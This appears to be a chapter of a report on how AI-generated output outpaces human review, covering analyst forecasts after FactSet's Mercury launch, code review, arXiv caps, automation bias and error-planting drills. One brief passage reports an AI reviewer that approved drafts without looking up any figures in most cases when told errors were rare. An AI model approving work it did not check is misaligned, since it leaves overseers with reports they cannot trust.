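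The volunteers had all their tasks on a screen at once, whereas an analyst usually finishes one forecast or draft before starting another. In 2019, Hirshleifer and colleagues studied days on which a financial analyst issued several earnings forecasts, and found that the forecasts got less accurate as the day went on. Xue and colleagues, who use the result as a benchmark, report that accuracy fell by 0.225 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in a forecast's rank in the day's sequence. Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the decline to decision fatigue, the tendency to make worse decisions after making many.

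Fatigue may not be the only reason later forecasts get less careful thought. Analysts give priority to the companies that matter most to their careers, so they may leave the less important ones until last and put less work into them.

Xue and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Driskill and colleagues, in which analysts responded more slowly when two or more companies they covered announced earnings on the same day. Neither study involved generative AI. Heavy workloads already made analysts slower and less accurate, so the question is whether AI reduces their workload or adds to it.

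### FactSet's AI launch as a natural experiment

On 14 December 2023 FactSet, which sells financial data to analysts, launched an AI platform called Mercury. Users could ask it questions in ordinary English and get answers from FactSet's databases. It could also draw charts and assemble presentations. Existing subscribers paid nothing extra. The rival providers Capital IQ and Bloomberg released comparable tools about a year or more later.

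Xue and colleagues treated the launch as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people and not for others. They collected US brokers' research reports from January 2022 to October 2024. Because one report can cover several companies, they counted each pair of report and company separately, which gave them 46,853 pairs from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. JPMorgan wrote 38% of the reports.

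Because the researchers could not see who used Mercury, they compared how reports citing FactSet as a source changed after the launch with how other reports changed over the same period. A change that affected all analysts, such as the spread of ChatGPT, should show up in both groups and cancel out. The researchers also adjusted for differences between analysts, each day's news, and year-to-year changes at particular companies and brokers.

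After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on more material.

| | Average before the launch | Estimated increase | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sources | 19.2 | 4.9 | 26% |
| Topics | 23.7 | 5.8 | 24% |
| Analytical methods | 8.1 | 1.7 | 21% |

Sources used for charts grew more than any other type of source, by 29%. Among methods, forecasting techniques grew by 27% and analyses of past trends by only 11%. This pattern is consistent with a tool that finds data and draws charts.

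Analysts were also 3.3 percentage points more likely to publish reports within three days of a company's earnings announcement. The average across the sample was 29%.

But the forecasts became less accurate. Xue and colleagues scored each analyst by comparing their error with the errors of others who had recently forecast the same company's earnings. If the typical error is 10 cents per share and the standard deviation of the errors is 5 cents, an analyst who is wrong by 8 cents scores (10 − 8) / 5 = 0.4. After the launch, this score fell by 0.157 in reports citing FactSet, relative to other reports. In the example, that would add about 0.8 cents to the analyst's error.

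This loss is small for any one forecast, and a client reading a single report would never notice it. However, the average score in the sample was only 0.435, so the fall equals more than a third of a new forecast's usual advantage over older ones.

Investors also reacted less to reports that cited FactSet after the launch. Trading normally rises around a report's publication, and for these reports the rise was smaller by an amount equal to 21% of the sample average. This may be because investors found the longer list of evidence harder to interpret or because the reports contained less new information, but trading volume alone can't show which.

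### Which analysts became less accurate

More sources also take longer to check. If each takes four minutes, 4.9 extra sources add about 20 minutes to a report, or an hour on a day when the analyst revises forecasts for three companies. An analyst who covers few companies and has several colleagues may have time for this.

Xue and colleagues therefore divided the analysts by workload in three ways. The table shows how much the accuracy score changed in each group.

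| Measure of workload | Heavier workload | Lighter workload | Chance of such a gap if workload made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies followed | −0.174 (more than the median) | +0.044 (fewer) | 2.9% |
| Size of the analyst's team | −0.191 (smaller) | −0.020 (larger) | 6.9% |
| Companies whose forecasts the analyst revised that day | −0.205 (two or more) | −0.066 (one) | 9.2% |

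The declines among busy analysts are all statistically significant, but the changes in the lighter groups are not. The gaps between the groups are less certain. The percentages in the last column count only gaps in the expected direction. Counting gaps in both directions would roughly double those percentages, putting all three above the usual 5% limit. All three measures show gaps in the same direction, which adds some support, but they aren't independent, since someone who follows many companies will also have more busy days.

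Analysts with lighter workloads had access to the same tool, but their forecasts did not become measurably more accurate either. The extra sources and methods seem to have made their reports richer without improving their final judgement.

Across the whole sample, analysts who followed more companies were, if anything, slightly more accurate, so a heavy workload was not obviously harmful by itself. The problem appeared when busy analysts also had AI giving them more to read.

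### Why Xue and colleagues blame human attention

The forecasts could also have got worse because Mercury supplied bad information. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained a computer program on the same kind of information and checked whether its forecasts got worse too.

The program was a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees into one prediction. For each report, it received counts of the positive, negative and neutral signals in the text, figures and tables, along with the company's past financial results and other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. They kept all the reports on one company from one year on the same side of each split, so that the program could not learn the answer for a test report from a similar report in the training data.

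In the test data, the human analysts' accuracy score fell by 0.100 after the launch. The program's score rose by 0.018, a difference small enough to be chance. The program also did no worse on reports by busy analysts. If the information had got worse, the program's score should have fallen too. Xue and colleagues conclude that the analysts had adequate information but not enough attention to make sense of it.

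The comparison is clever but leaves some doubt. Past earnings and other analysts' forecasts are probably strong predictors, and if the program relied mostly on those, it might have done well even if the reports had got worse. Xue and colleagues also acknowledge that the program learned from some data that were not yet available when the analysts made their forecasts.

In a separate test, the positive and negative signals in the reports predicted whether earnings would rise or fall about as well as before. This strengthens the case, because the signals should have become worse predictors if AI had filled the reports with false or irrelevant evidence. The reports also didn't become more repetitive or harder to read.

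Rushing is another possible cause, but reports published within three days of an earnings announcement did not show a larger fall in accuracy than other reports. This suggests that a heavy workload affects analysts differently from a tight deadline on a single task, although analysts who publish quickly aren't necessarily working carelessly.

How attention failed is less clear. Xue and colleagues found that reports contained slightly more conflicting evidence after the launch, and that reports with more conflicting evidence had less accurate forecasts. But multiplied together, the two estimates account for only about 0.004 (0.016 × 0.256) of the 0.157 fall, or less than 3%. Conflicting evidence, at least as they measured it, was therefore not the main problem. Analysts may have spread the same amount of thought over more material.

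### How far the FactSet result goes

Some analysts who cite FactSet will have looked up a share price in its ordinary database rather than used Mercury, and some who don't cite it may have used ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues argue that these misclassifications would make the two groups look more alike and so hide part of the effect.

A more serious problem is that the groups changed as the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter before the launch to nearly half by late 2024. The later FactSet group therefore includes analysts who would not have been in the earlier one. If those analysts differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, that could explain some of the fall. This is less likely because the results were similar when the researchers grouped whole analyst teams or brokers by whether they ever cited FactSet, and because reports citing the other data providers showed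 no comparable change.

Mercury was also an early tool, and the data end in October 2024. Today's models make fewer mistakes and are better at combining evidence, so they might leave the analyst with less to do, but they can also produce much more material.

The researchers never observed anyone accepting a wrong AI output. An analyst may have drawn the wrong conclusion by reading twelve correct sources too quickly. The study is good evidence that judgement suffers when busy people get more information, but only indirect evidence for Pfaff's concern that they accept AI's errors uncritically.

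The result also seems to conflict with the finding that Italian analysts' forecasts got worse when they temporarily lost access to ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT mainly took over routine work, which freed up attention, whereas Mercury gave analysts more to consider. They did not test this directly, but the distinction is sensible. For example, an analyst who has to read ten filings may save an hour by using a summary, but being given ten more filings can add an hour of work.

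### One reviewer and twice as many reports

AI can also increase a reviewer's workload by helping colleagues write more. Suppose a reviewer has 320 minutes a day and needs four minutes to check a claim, which is enough time for one 80-claim report. If the team starts using AI to write two such reports a day and doesn't add a second reviewer, the reviewer has only two minutes per claim on average.

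As in the earlier examples, 5% of the claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong claims they check. The formula for escaped errors gives these daily totals:

| The reviewer's day | Calculation | Expected escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| One report, all 80 claims checked | 80 × 0.05 × (1 − 1 × 0.7) | 1.2 |
| Two reports, 80 of 160 claims checked | 160 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) | 5.2 |
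| Two reports, with the catch rate down to 60% | 160 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) | 5.6 |
| Two reports, with 80% of the errors in the checked half | 160 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) | 3.5 |

Output doubles, but escaped errors more than quadruple, from 1.2 to 5.2 a day, because the average number per report also rises, from 1.2 to 2.6.

Nearly all of the increase in missed errors comes from lost coverage. The reviewer in this example would let through four more errors a day even if they stayed as alert and conscientious as ever. If the extra work tired them enough to lower their catch rate from 70% to 60%, that would add only another 0.4 errors.

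Dividing the time differently doesn't help if both reports are equally error-prone. A reviewer who checks the first report fully and ignores the second lets through 1.2 errors in the first and four in the second, again a total of 5.2. Checking the riskiest claims in both reports does help, but still leaves almost three times as many errors as before.

A more accurate AI tool could make up for the lost coverage. To get back to 1.2 escaped errors a day with half the claims checked, the share of wrong claims would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2%. A better model could achieve that, but the team would have to measure its error rate to know. Someone who sees that output has doubled may not notice that coverage has halved, because they can count reports without counting the claims in them.

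### A software company that doubled its output

A similar change happened at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure this by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that it has accepted. A colleague normally reviews a pull request before it is merged, much as a supervisor reviews an analyst's draft.

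*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI use, which in their main estimate increased a developer's output by about half.

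Some developers also joined during this time, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, and the load per reviewer doubled. This is what happened to the reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approval by a person without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
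| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, roughly 39 received a written comment from a reviewer and 61 did not. By April 2026, those 100 had grown to about 310, of which roughly 65 received a comment and 245 did not. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but about four times as many received no comment.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and simply clicked "approve" on everything else. Some silent approvals may be for good changes that the reviewer read closely, but that is unlikely to be the main reason the share of reviews with comments fell just as the workload doubled.

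Careful review did not speed up either. Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar ones written without it. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, although the figures in the two reports suggest that many more errors should have escaped. A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused a problem. He and colleagues also found that in the week after an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The developers seem to have been busier in general rather than busier repairing mistakes.

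Less reassuringly, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. AI tools also tend to write clearer titles, which makes bug fixes easier to count.

### Whether automatic tests explain the difference

Busy financial analysts made worse forecasts, but busy code reviewers apparently didn't let through more bad code than usual. One likely reason is that software can be tested automatically. Companies often test every proposed change by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one. These tests are just as thorough when the reviewers are overworked. Intelligence assessments have no equivalent, although a spreadsheet that recalculates every total comes close for part of a financial report.

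He and colleagues did not measure what the tests caught, so their study can't confirm this explanation. Some of the company's automated accounts reported on "coverage", which in software usually means the share of the code that the tests run. This suggests that the company used such tests, but not that the tests prevented the missing errors.

The study documents the rapid growth of AI review. The AI reviewers may have caught mistakes that people used to catch, or the AI-written code may have had fewer mistakes to begin with. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing well-tested parts of the code with poorly tested ones to see whether faults increased only where the tests were weak.

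Reverts are also a crude measure of quality. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out a slower decline.

Earnings forecasts are much easier to score than code. Every company eventually reports its earnings, so Xue and colleagues could compare about 33,000 forecasts with the results and detect a drop in accuracy that averaged less than a cent in the example above. A similarly small decline in the quality of the company's code would probably not have shown up in the number of reverts.

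Most analysis is hard to score for accuracy. No automatic process reverses an intelligence assessment when it is wrong, and the event it warns about may never happen. If an organisation doubles its output and sees no increase in corrections, that therefore does not show that its reviewers are coping.

Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests between early 2024 and June 2026. Among those without detectable AI use, the share that received formal human review stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with detectable AI use, comments per thousand lines fell to 36%.

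Some of this drop may be harmless, because AI tools can write long, routine passages of code that give a reviewer little to comment on. Still, a manager who tracked only the share of code changes that were reviewed would have missed the drop, since that share barely moved while comments per line fell by more than half.

In reviewers' experience, having their own AI tools has not removed the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed code reviewers and tested whether those who used AI for reviewing, or saw AI's comments more often, had less difficulty with the volume of work. The results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates this difficulty. The survey can't show that AI review is useless, because interviews suggested that people may turn to it when they already have too much to review. Its users would then report more difficulty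 even if it helped them.

### Checking as the bottleneck in science

Scientists face similar limits. At a Google event in October 2025, Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on the company's AI system for generating research ideas, said that the difficulty was shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Buntz (2025) explains in *Google on how AI will extend researchers* that AI can propose thousands of ideas, more than a laboratory can test. Google has an interest in presenting its system as highly productive, but a list of ideas is easy to produce, and each experiment still takes time and materials.

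Checking already takes up some of the time that scientists save by using AI. OpenAI surveyed 251 scientists, who said that ChatGPT let them do research tasks nearly twice as fast. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). The other 55% may have received answers that needed no correction, or they may not have checked. The wider study covered scientists who had signed up for OpenAI's free research version of ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

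Other people then have to deal with the extra papers. Researchers post early versions of their papers on arXiv, a public repository, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators must screen every submission before it appears, though they don't carry out a full peer review.

The repository received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

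Until recently, the time it takes to write a paper limited how many one person could submit to arXiv, and moderators stepped in only when someone submitted far more than that. Boboris writes that this limit may no longer hold because of AI. On 1 October 2026 arXiv therefore temporarily capped submissions at two per person per month while it works out new rules and improves its moderation tools.

The Insider (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards arXiv's cap because they also take up moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the repository's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of that time. If so, a limit per person is better targeted than a limit on total submissions, since most researchers never write three papers in a month.

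In October, the cap's first month, submissions rose by another 4% to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, because submissions might have risen even more without it. But a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so a team of five can still submit ten papers a month. A limit per person also doesn't stop the total from growing if more people submit.

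## Organising review so that checking happens

An organisation that can't limit how much work arrives can still change how its reviewers handle it. Assigning a reviewer is not enough. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

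Review can work much better than this. The overview *For the record*, which covers software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Part of the difference may be that a garbled word is easier to notice than plausible but wrong advice.

### Writing a judgement first

Organisations can have the reviewer read the main sources and write down a conclusion before opening the AI's draft. Comparing this note with the final decision shows where the draft changed the reviewer's mind. Researchers measure reliance on AI in the same way, for example in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

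*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, having people decide before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, but people preferred designs without this requirement. Later results are mixed. Under a time limit, answering first helped participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study avoid following some flawed advice, but it led participants in Kokje and colleagues' study to reject more good advice as well.

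A written list of what the draft should contain may help reviewers notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested this on AI judges that compared notes on medical consultations with the transcripts. Each incomplete note was paired with a complete version. Judges that gave each note a single score ranked the complete one higher only 53% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Software that first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked whether the note included each one got 79% right.

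Giving the software the list but still asking for a single score produced only about a third of the improvement. A human reviewer might also do better with a checklist that requires an answer for every item, but the experiment did not test people. When the software judged notes without a twin, its best rule caught only about 21% of those with an omission and wrongly flagged 2% of the complete ones.

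The main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to read the sources before knowing which ones matter. The extra time is easier to justify for an assessment that could change a decision than for a daily summary. The measure also fails if reviewers read the draft first and then write a supposedly independent note that matches it. A manager can prevent this by releasing the draft only after the reviewer has filed the note.

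### Prompts that force a pause

Software can also make reviewers answer a question before they approve a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two such prompts on 214 people. Each person reviewed five AI-written texts, along with the AI's plan for each. The researchers had planted errors in three of them.

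One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan. Another had to say what would happen if a key step changed. A third did both, and a fourth had no prompt. The "assumptions" group accepted faulty work significantly less often than the "what if" group, but not significantly less often than the group without a prompt. The abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

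A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups for accuracy in exactly the opposite order to the raw scores, with the assumptions group last instead of first. It also makes the tasks with errors look easier, although people did worse on them. One of the two analyses may have right and wrong answers reversed. Until someone settles this, the experiment is a weak reason to buy software with such prompts.

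The prompts did not measurably increase mental effort. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful even though it did worse, so staff opinion is a poor way to choose between prompts. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found such prompts made automation bias worse. It also mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who may start to dismiss warnings when they get too many. A reviewer who sees the same question on every draft will probably learn to click through it.

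### A second reviewer

The person who commissioned a draft is a poor choice as its only reviewer. They may have asked for a particular conclusion, and people in Kokje and colleagues' experiment followed AI advice more often when they had requested the advice. A second reviewer who had no part in the request would be free of both influences.

Suppose two people each check all 80 claims in the report with four errors, and each catches 70% of the errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given error 9% of the time, so together they will miss about 0.4 errors on average, compared with 1.2 for one reviewer. In practice, people tend to miss the same errors. If two of the errors are easy (95% caught) and two are hard (45% caught), each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but together they miss about 0.6 errors.

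For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Adding reviewers may therefore not do much to help find missing information unless at least one of them knows what should be there.

The choice of second reviewer also matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study of twelve radiologists who individually noticed between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment showed that seniority does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors.

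A full second review doubles the checking time. It is quicker for the second person to check only a random sample of what the first accepted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing the cases in which people agreed with the AI as well as those in which they disagreed. This is sensible because a team that discusses only disputed claims will miss the errors that everyone accepted. Second review fails when each person assumes that the other did the checking, so the second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict.

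### Feedback and personal accountability

A manager can help reviewers learn from the errors they miss by keeping a list of those that clients, colleagues or later checks find, and showing each one to the person who approved the work. Pay and immediate feedback made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but feedback at work is slower and usually covers only the errors that someone notices.

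Accountability means that a named reviewer must be able to explain why they accepted a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation bias, most of which come from work on older kinds of automation.

Experiments with money at stake give indirect evidence. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people were more likely to overrule AI advice when money was at stake, and their accuracy improved, but they still rarely admitted to not knowing. In one experiment, people without AI chose "I don't know" about 35% of the time, compared with 1% for people with AI advice. Putting money at stake raised the rate for people with AI advice only to 7%. A manager who wants honest reviews should therefore make it easy to return a claim as "not verified", without treating this as a failure.

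Accountability is easy to announce, but reviewers can easily end up signing off on work without checking it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Green's 2022 argument that human oversight of government algorithms works as a rubber stamp in practice. Blaming the reviewer can also hide the manager's part in the problem, because a reviewer who is given two minutes per claim can't make up for the lack of time by being more conscientious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that many causes of automation bias lie with the organisation that uses the AI, while the EU law puts the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the company that provides the system.

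### Limits on the number of claims

A manager can limit how much each person reviews in a day. The limit should be set in claims rather than pages, because ten pages may contain 20 claims or 200. For the reviewer in the earlier workload example, it would be 80 claims a day. Once a reviewer reaches the limit, the remaining drafts wait, go to someone else or go out labelled as not fully checked.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. The study of code reviewers by He and colleagues and the study of financial analysts by Xue and colleagues show what happens under heavy workloads, but neither tested a limit. Limits also delay work. They fail if managers lift them whenever the team is busy, because that is when reviewers need them most.

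### What training has achieved

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 32 US government intelligence analysts tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online session and then judged 40 different images. In the session, they saw 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and were shown faults such as distorted hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows.

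The researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. These are the approximate results:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% | 73% | +1 |
| Set B first | 68% | 78% | +10 |

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points, from 72% to 82%. But the 9 points are the difference between the two groups' changes in the table, which mainly reflects how much harder one set of images was. If set B was harder, the first group's improvement would look too small and the second group's too large. Averaging the two changes cancels out the difference in difficulty and gives an improvement of about 5.5 points.

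The same correction also changes Kamali and colleagues' finding that the gain came mainly from real images. They report gains of 14 points on real images and 4 on AI-generated ones, but averaging across the groups gives about 3 and 8. Their separate analysis, which averages the groups, also fits the averaged figures. In that analysis, the analysts still got better at telling the images apart, by an amount unlikely to be due to chance.

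Some of the gain may have come from practice, because no group did both rounds without the training. The researchers tested the analysts only right after the training, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted. The analysts also knew they were looking for fakes, and they took an average of 27 seconds per image.

The experiment shows that working analysts can probably learn to recognise visible faults from a short session, but it can't show that training makes them better at checking AI-written analysis. A wrong profit figure looks just like a right one, so the reviewer has to decide to check it against the accounts, and learning where to look in a picture doesn't teach that habit.

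Other training studies measure even less relevant outcomes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored 55.2 on a self-rated AI literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a control group. People who rate themselves as more knowledgeable don't necessarily catch more errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of older automation also gave little reason to expect training to cure automation bias.

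Training still takes only half an hour. It is most likely to help if it teaches a specific check, such as reading the date above a column of accounts, and if the manager then measures whether people do it.

### Pfaff's five recommendations

Pfaff makes five recommendations for intelligence agencies that use generative AI. Some would change how people check a draft, while others would mostly leave a better record of it.

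| Recommendation | Likely effect on checking |
|---|---|
| Mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts | Mostly documents |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis | Changes checking, if people do the work themselves |
| Combine several AI models with human judgement | Could change checking |
| Train analysts in the limits of AI | Might change checking, but the evidence is thin |
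| Introduce audit logs, validation steps and reviews of past mistakes | Validation steps change checking; the rest mostly documents |

The second recommendation is the most promising, because an analyst whose job is to argue against a draft has to look for evidence it left out. But a language model can write a dissenting section in seconds, and if the analyst uses one, the requirement adds more text to review.

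Using several models can help analysts find more errors, as Litvak's results suggest. It can also mislead an analyst who treats agreement among three models as independent confirmation, because all three may have used the same reports and missed the same exercise at Port Sel.

Records can still help a reviewer who uses them. The prompt in the Tarn example showed that someone had asked for a warning. Reviews of past mistakes would also improve checking if the findings reached the people who had approved the drafts.

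None of the five recommendations directly addresses the time pressure and heavy workloads that Pfaff warns about. An agency could adopt all of them and still give one reviewer twice as many drafts as before.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A manager can find out how many errors reviewers miss by planting some. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this as a routine exercise, similar to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They describe how to run it but do not test whether it improves review. The basic procedure is:

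1. Save a clean copy of the draft.
2. Change some correct claims so that they are wrong, and record every change.
3. Give the altered draft to reviewers who don't know which claims have changed.
4. Count the planted and the genuine errors they find.
5. Return to the clean copy and correct only the genuine errors.

Suppose reviewers check every claim in a batch of drafts and find 14 of 20 planted errors, along with 35 genuine ones. They caught 70% of the planted errors. If they also caught 70% of the genuine errors, there were 35/0.7 = 50 of them, and 15 are still in the drafts.

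This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 planted errors. The true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%, which would mean between 6 and 38 missed real errors. Planting a few errors every month and combining the results gives a better estimate without putting too many in any one draft.

If reviewers check only some of the claims, the 70% combines coverage and catch rate. Suppose their notes show that they checked 16 of the 20 altered claims and caught 14 of those errors. Their coverage was 80% and their catch rate was 87.5%, so more time or a better way to choose claims would help them more than a course on spotting errors.

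The calculation also works only if planted errors are as hard to find as genuine ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors but only half of the genuine ones, the drafts contained 70 genuine errors and 35 remain. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught 53% of planted numerical errors but only 9% of planted citation errors, so a test could be badly misleading if its mix of error types differs from that of the genuine errors.

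*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a more realistic mix of errors for finance: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date figure, another company's figure, swapped digits and a ratio with the wrong numerator. A team can also reuse errors that its own AI tool has made, but somebody caught those errors, so they may be easier to catch than the ones nobody noticed.

Omissions are difficult to plant. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that 44% of attempts to remove a fact completely from a medical note failed the study's checks. A manager who deletes a sentence should check that the same information doesn't appear elsewhere in the draft.

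The same method works for software checkers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 54 of 90 planted mistakes, or 60%. It also found 263 genuine mistakes in 60 published papers, all confirmed by people. If genuine mistakes were as easy to find as planted ones, the papers contained about 438 genuine mistakes in total.

### Removing planted errors and keeping the test fair

A planted error that reaches a client is worse than no test, so someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of planted errors and block publication until the clean copy is back in place. They should also tell reviewers about the errors as soon as the test ends, because a reviewer may already have copied a wrong figure into an email or calculation.

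Hunter and colleagues advise against live drills where the risk is too high, such as in the control of nuclear weapons. An urgent warning to a military commander is a similar case. The agency can test reviewers on an old draft instead, but they may behave differently if they know that nothing depends on it.

Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. If the manager always swaps two digits, reviewers will look for swapped digits, and their scores will rise while they miss other errors, such as a profit figure taken from the wrong year. Varying the kinds of error helps, as does leaving some drafts unaltered. The manager should also count how many correct claims reviewers reject, since a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting every claim.

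Hunter and colleagues warn of this over-correction, and of low morale among people who feel their employer is trying to trick them. Some may switch to outside AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. A manager can reduce these risks by announcing that tests will take place, explaining the results and using them first to fix workloads.

Expecting errors can also lead a reviewer to check more. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer could look up figures in company accounts before approving a draft. When its instructions gave the error rate as 2%, it looked up nothing in three out of four cases, but it checked more when the stated rate was higher. The test didn't involve people, but they may respond the same way.

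### Signs that nobody really checked

An outsider usually sees only the records of a review, such as its timing and the edits. Four patterns in these records suggest a nominal review, in which someone approved the work without examining it, though each can have an innocent explanation.

A short review time can be a sign that some claims went unchecked. Suppose a ten-page report contains 80 claims and the reviewer approves it after 20 minutes. That is two minutes per page but only 15 seconds per claim. People in the CSIRO experiment took about 46 seconds per answer, and they could open the article with one click. The reviewer may, however, have checked an earlier version, worked from a printed copy or concentrated on the ten riskiest claims. Notes showing which claims they chose would support the last explanation.

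When a reviewer accepts nearly every report unchanged, they may not be checking properly, or the tool may be very accurate. If 5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, only about 6% of 80-claim reports should pass without a correction, so fifty in a row would be very suspicious. But if only one claim in 1,000 is wrong, about 95% of the reports would pass unchanged even under careful review. A separate check of a random sample can show which explanation is right.

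People sometimes accept little of what AI produces in live use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. This low rate doesn't prove that they checked the drafts carefully, because the system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and they may have ignored many without reading them.

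A reviewer who never opened the company's accounts can't have compared the draft with them, so a log with no record of sources opened suggests that the reviewer may not have checked it. But they may have used a paper copy, a separate classified system or a file they had downloaded earlier. Opening a document also doesn't mean reading it. The official who checked Deloitte's footnotes for broken links would have left a record of opening the sources, even though that check doesn't require reading them.

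If every edit changes a comma or softens a phrase, the reviewer may have read the draft without testing its claims. Measuring the amount of editing doesn't help much. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers often use edit distance, which counts how much of the text changed. Rewriting a greeting can score higher on this measure than correcting $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion. It is also possible that the facts were already right, or that an earlier reviewer had corrected them. Earlier versions of the draft should show any such corrections.

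An outsider who sees several of these signs can pick five claims that the conclusion depends on and ask the reviewer to find the supporting passage for each. A reviewer who checked the claims recently should be able to do this in a few minutes. If the reviewer can't, the outsider should check the claims directly, because a poorly reviewed report may still be right.

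## How the analyst's job changes when evaluation replaces writing

An analyst who wrote a report can usually find the passage behind a claim quickly, because they had the source open when they wrote the sentence, while a reviewer has to look for it. As AI does more of the drafting, fewer people will know the sources as well as a writer does, and good review often depends on that knowledge.

### What writing teaches

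Much of what analysts learn while writing never appears in the text. These examples are hypothetical.

| What the writer does | What the writer learns | What the finished text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reads forty field reports and uses ten | Which sources contradict each other | Ten endnotes |
| Looks up a profit figure in the accounts | How the company names its financial years | One number |
| Tries an explanation and drops it | Which evidence ruled it out | At most a sentence on alternatives |
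| Changes the assumptions in a forecast | Which assumption matters most | One forecast |
| Struggles to write a clear sentence | That the argument has a gap | No sign of the struggle |

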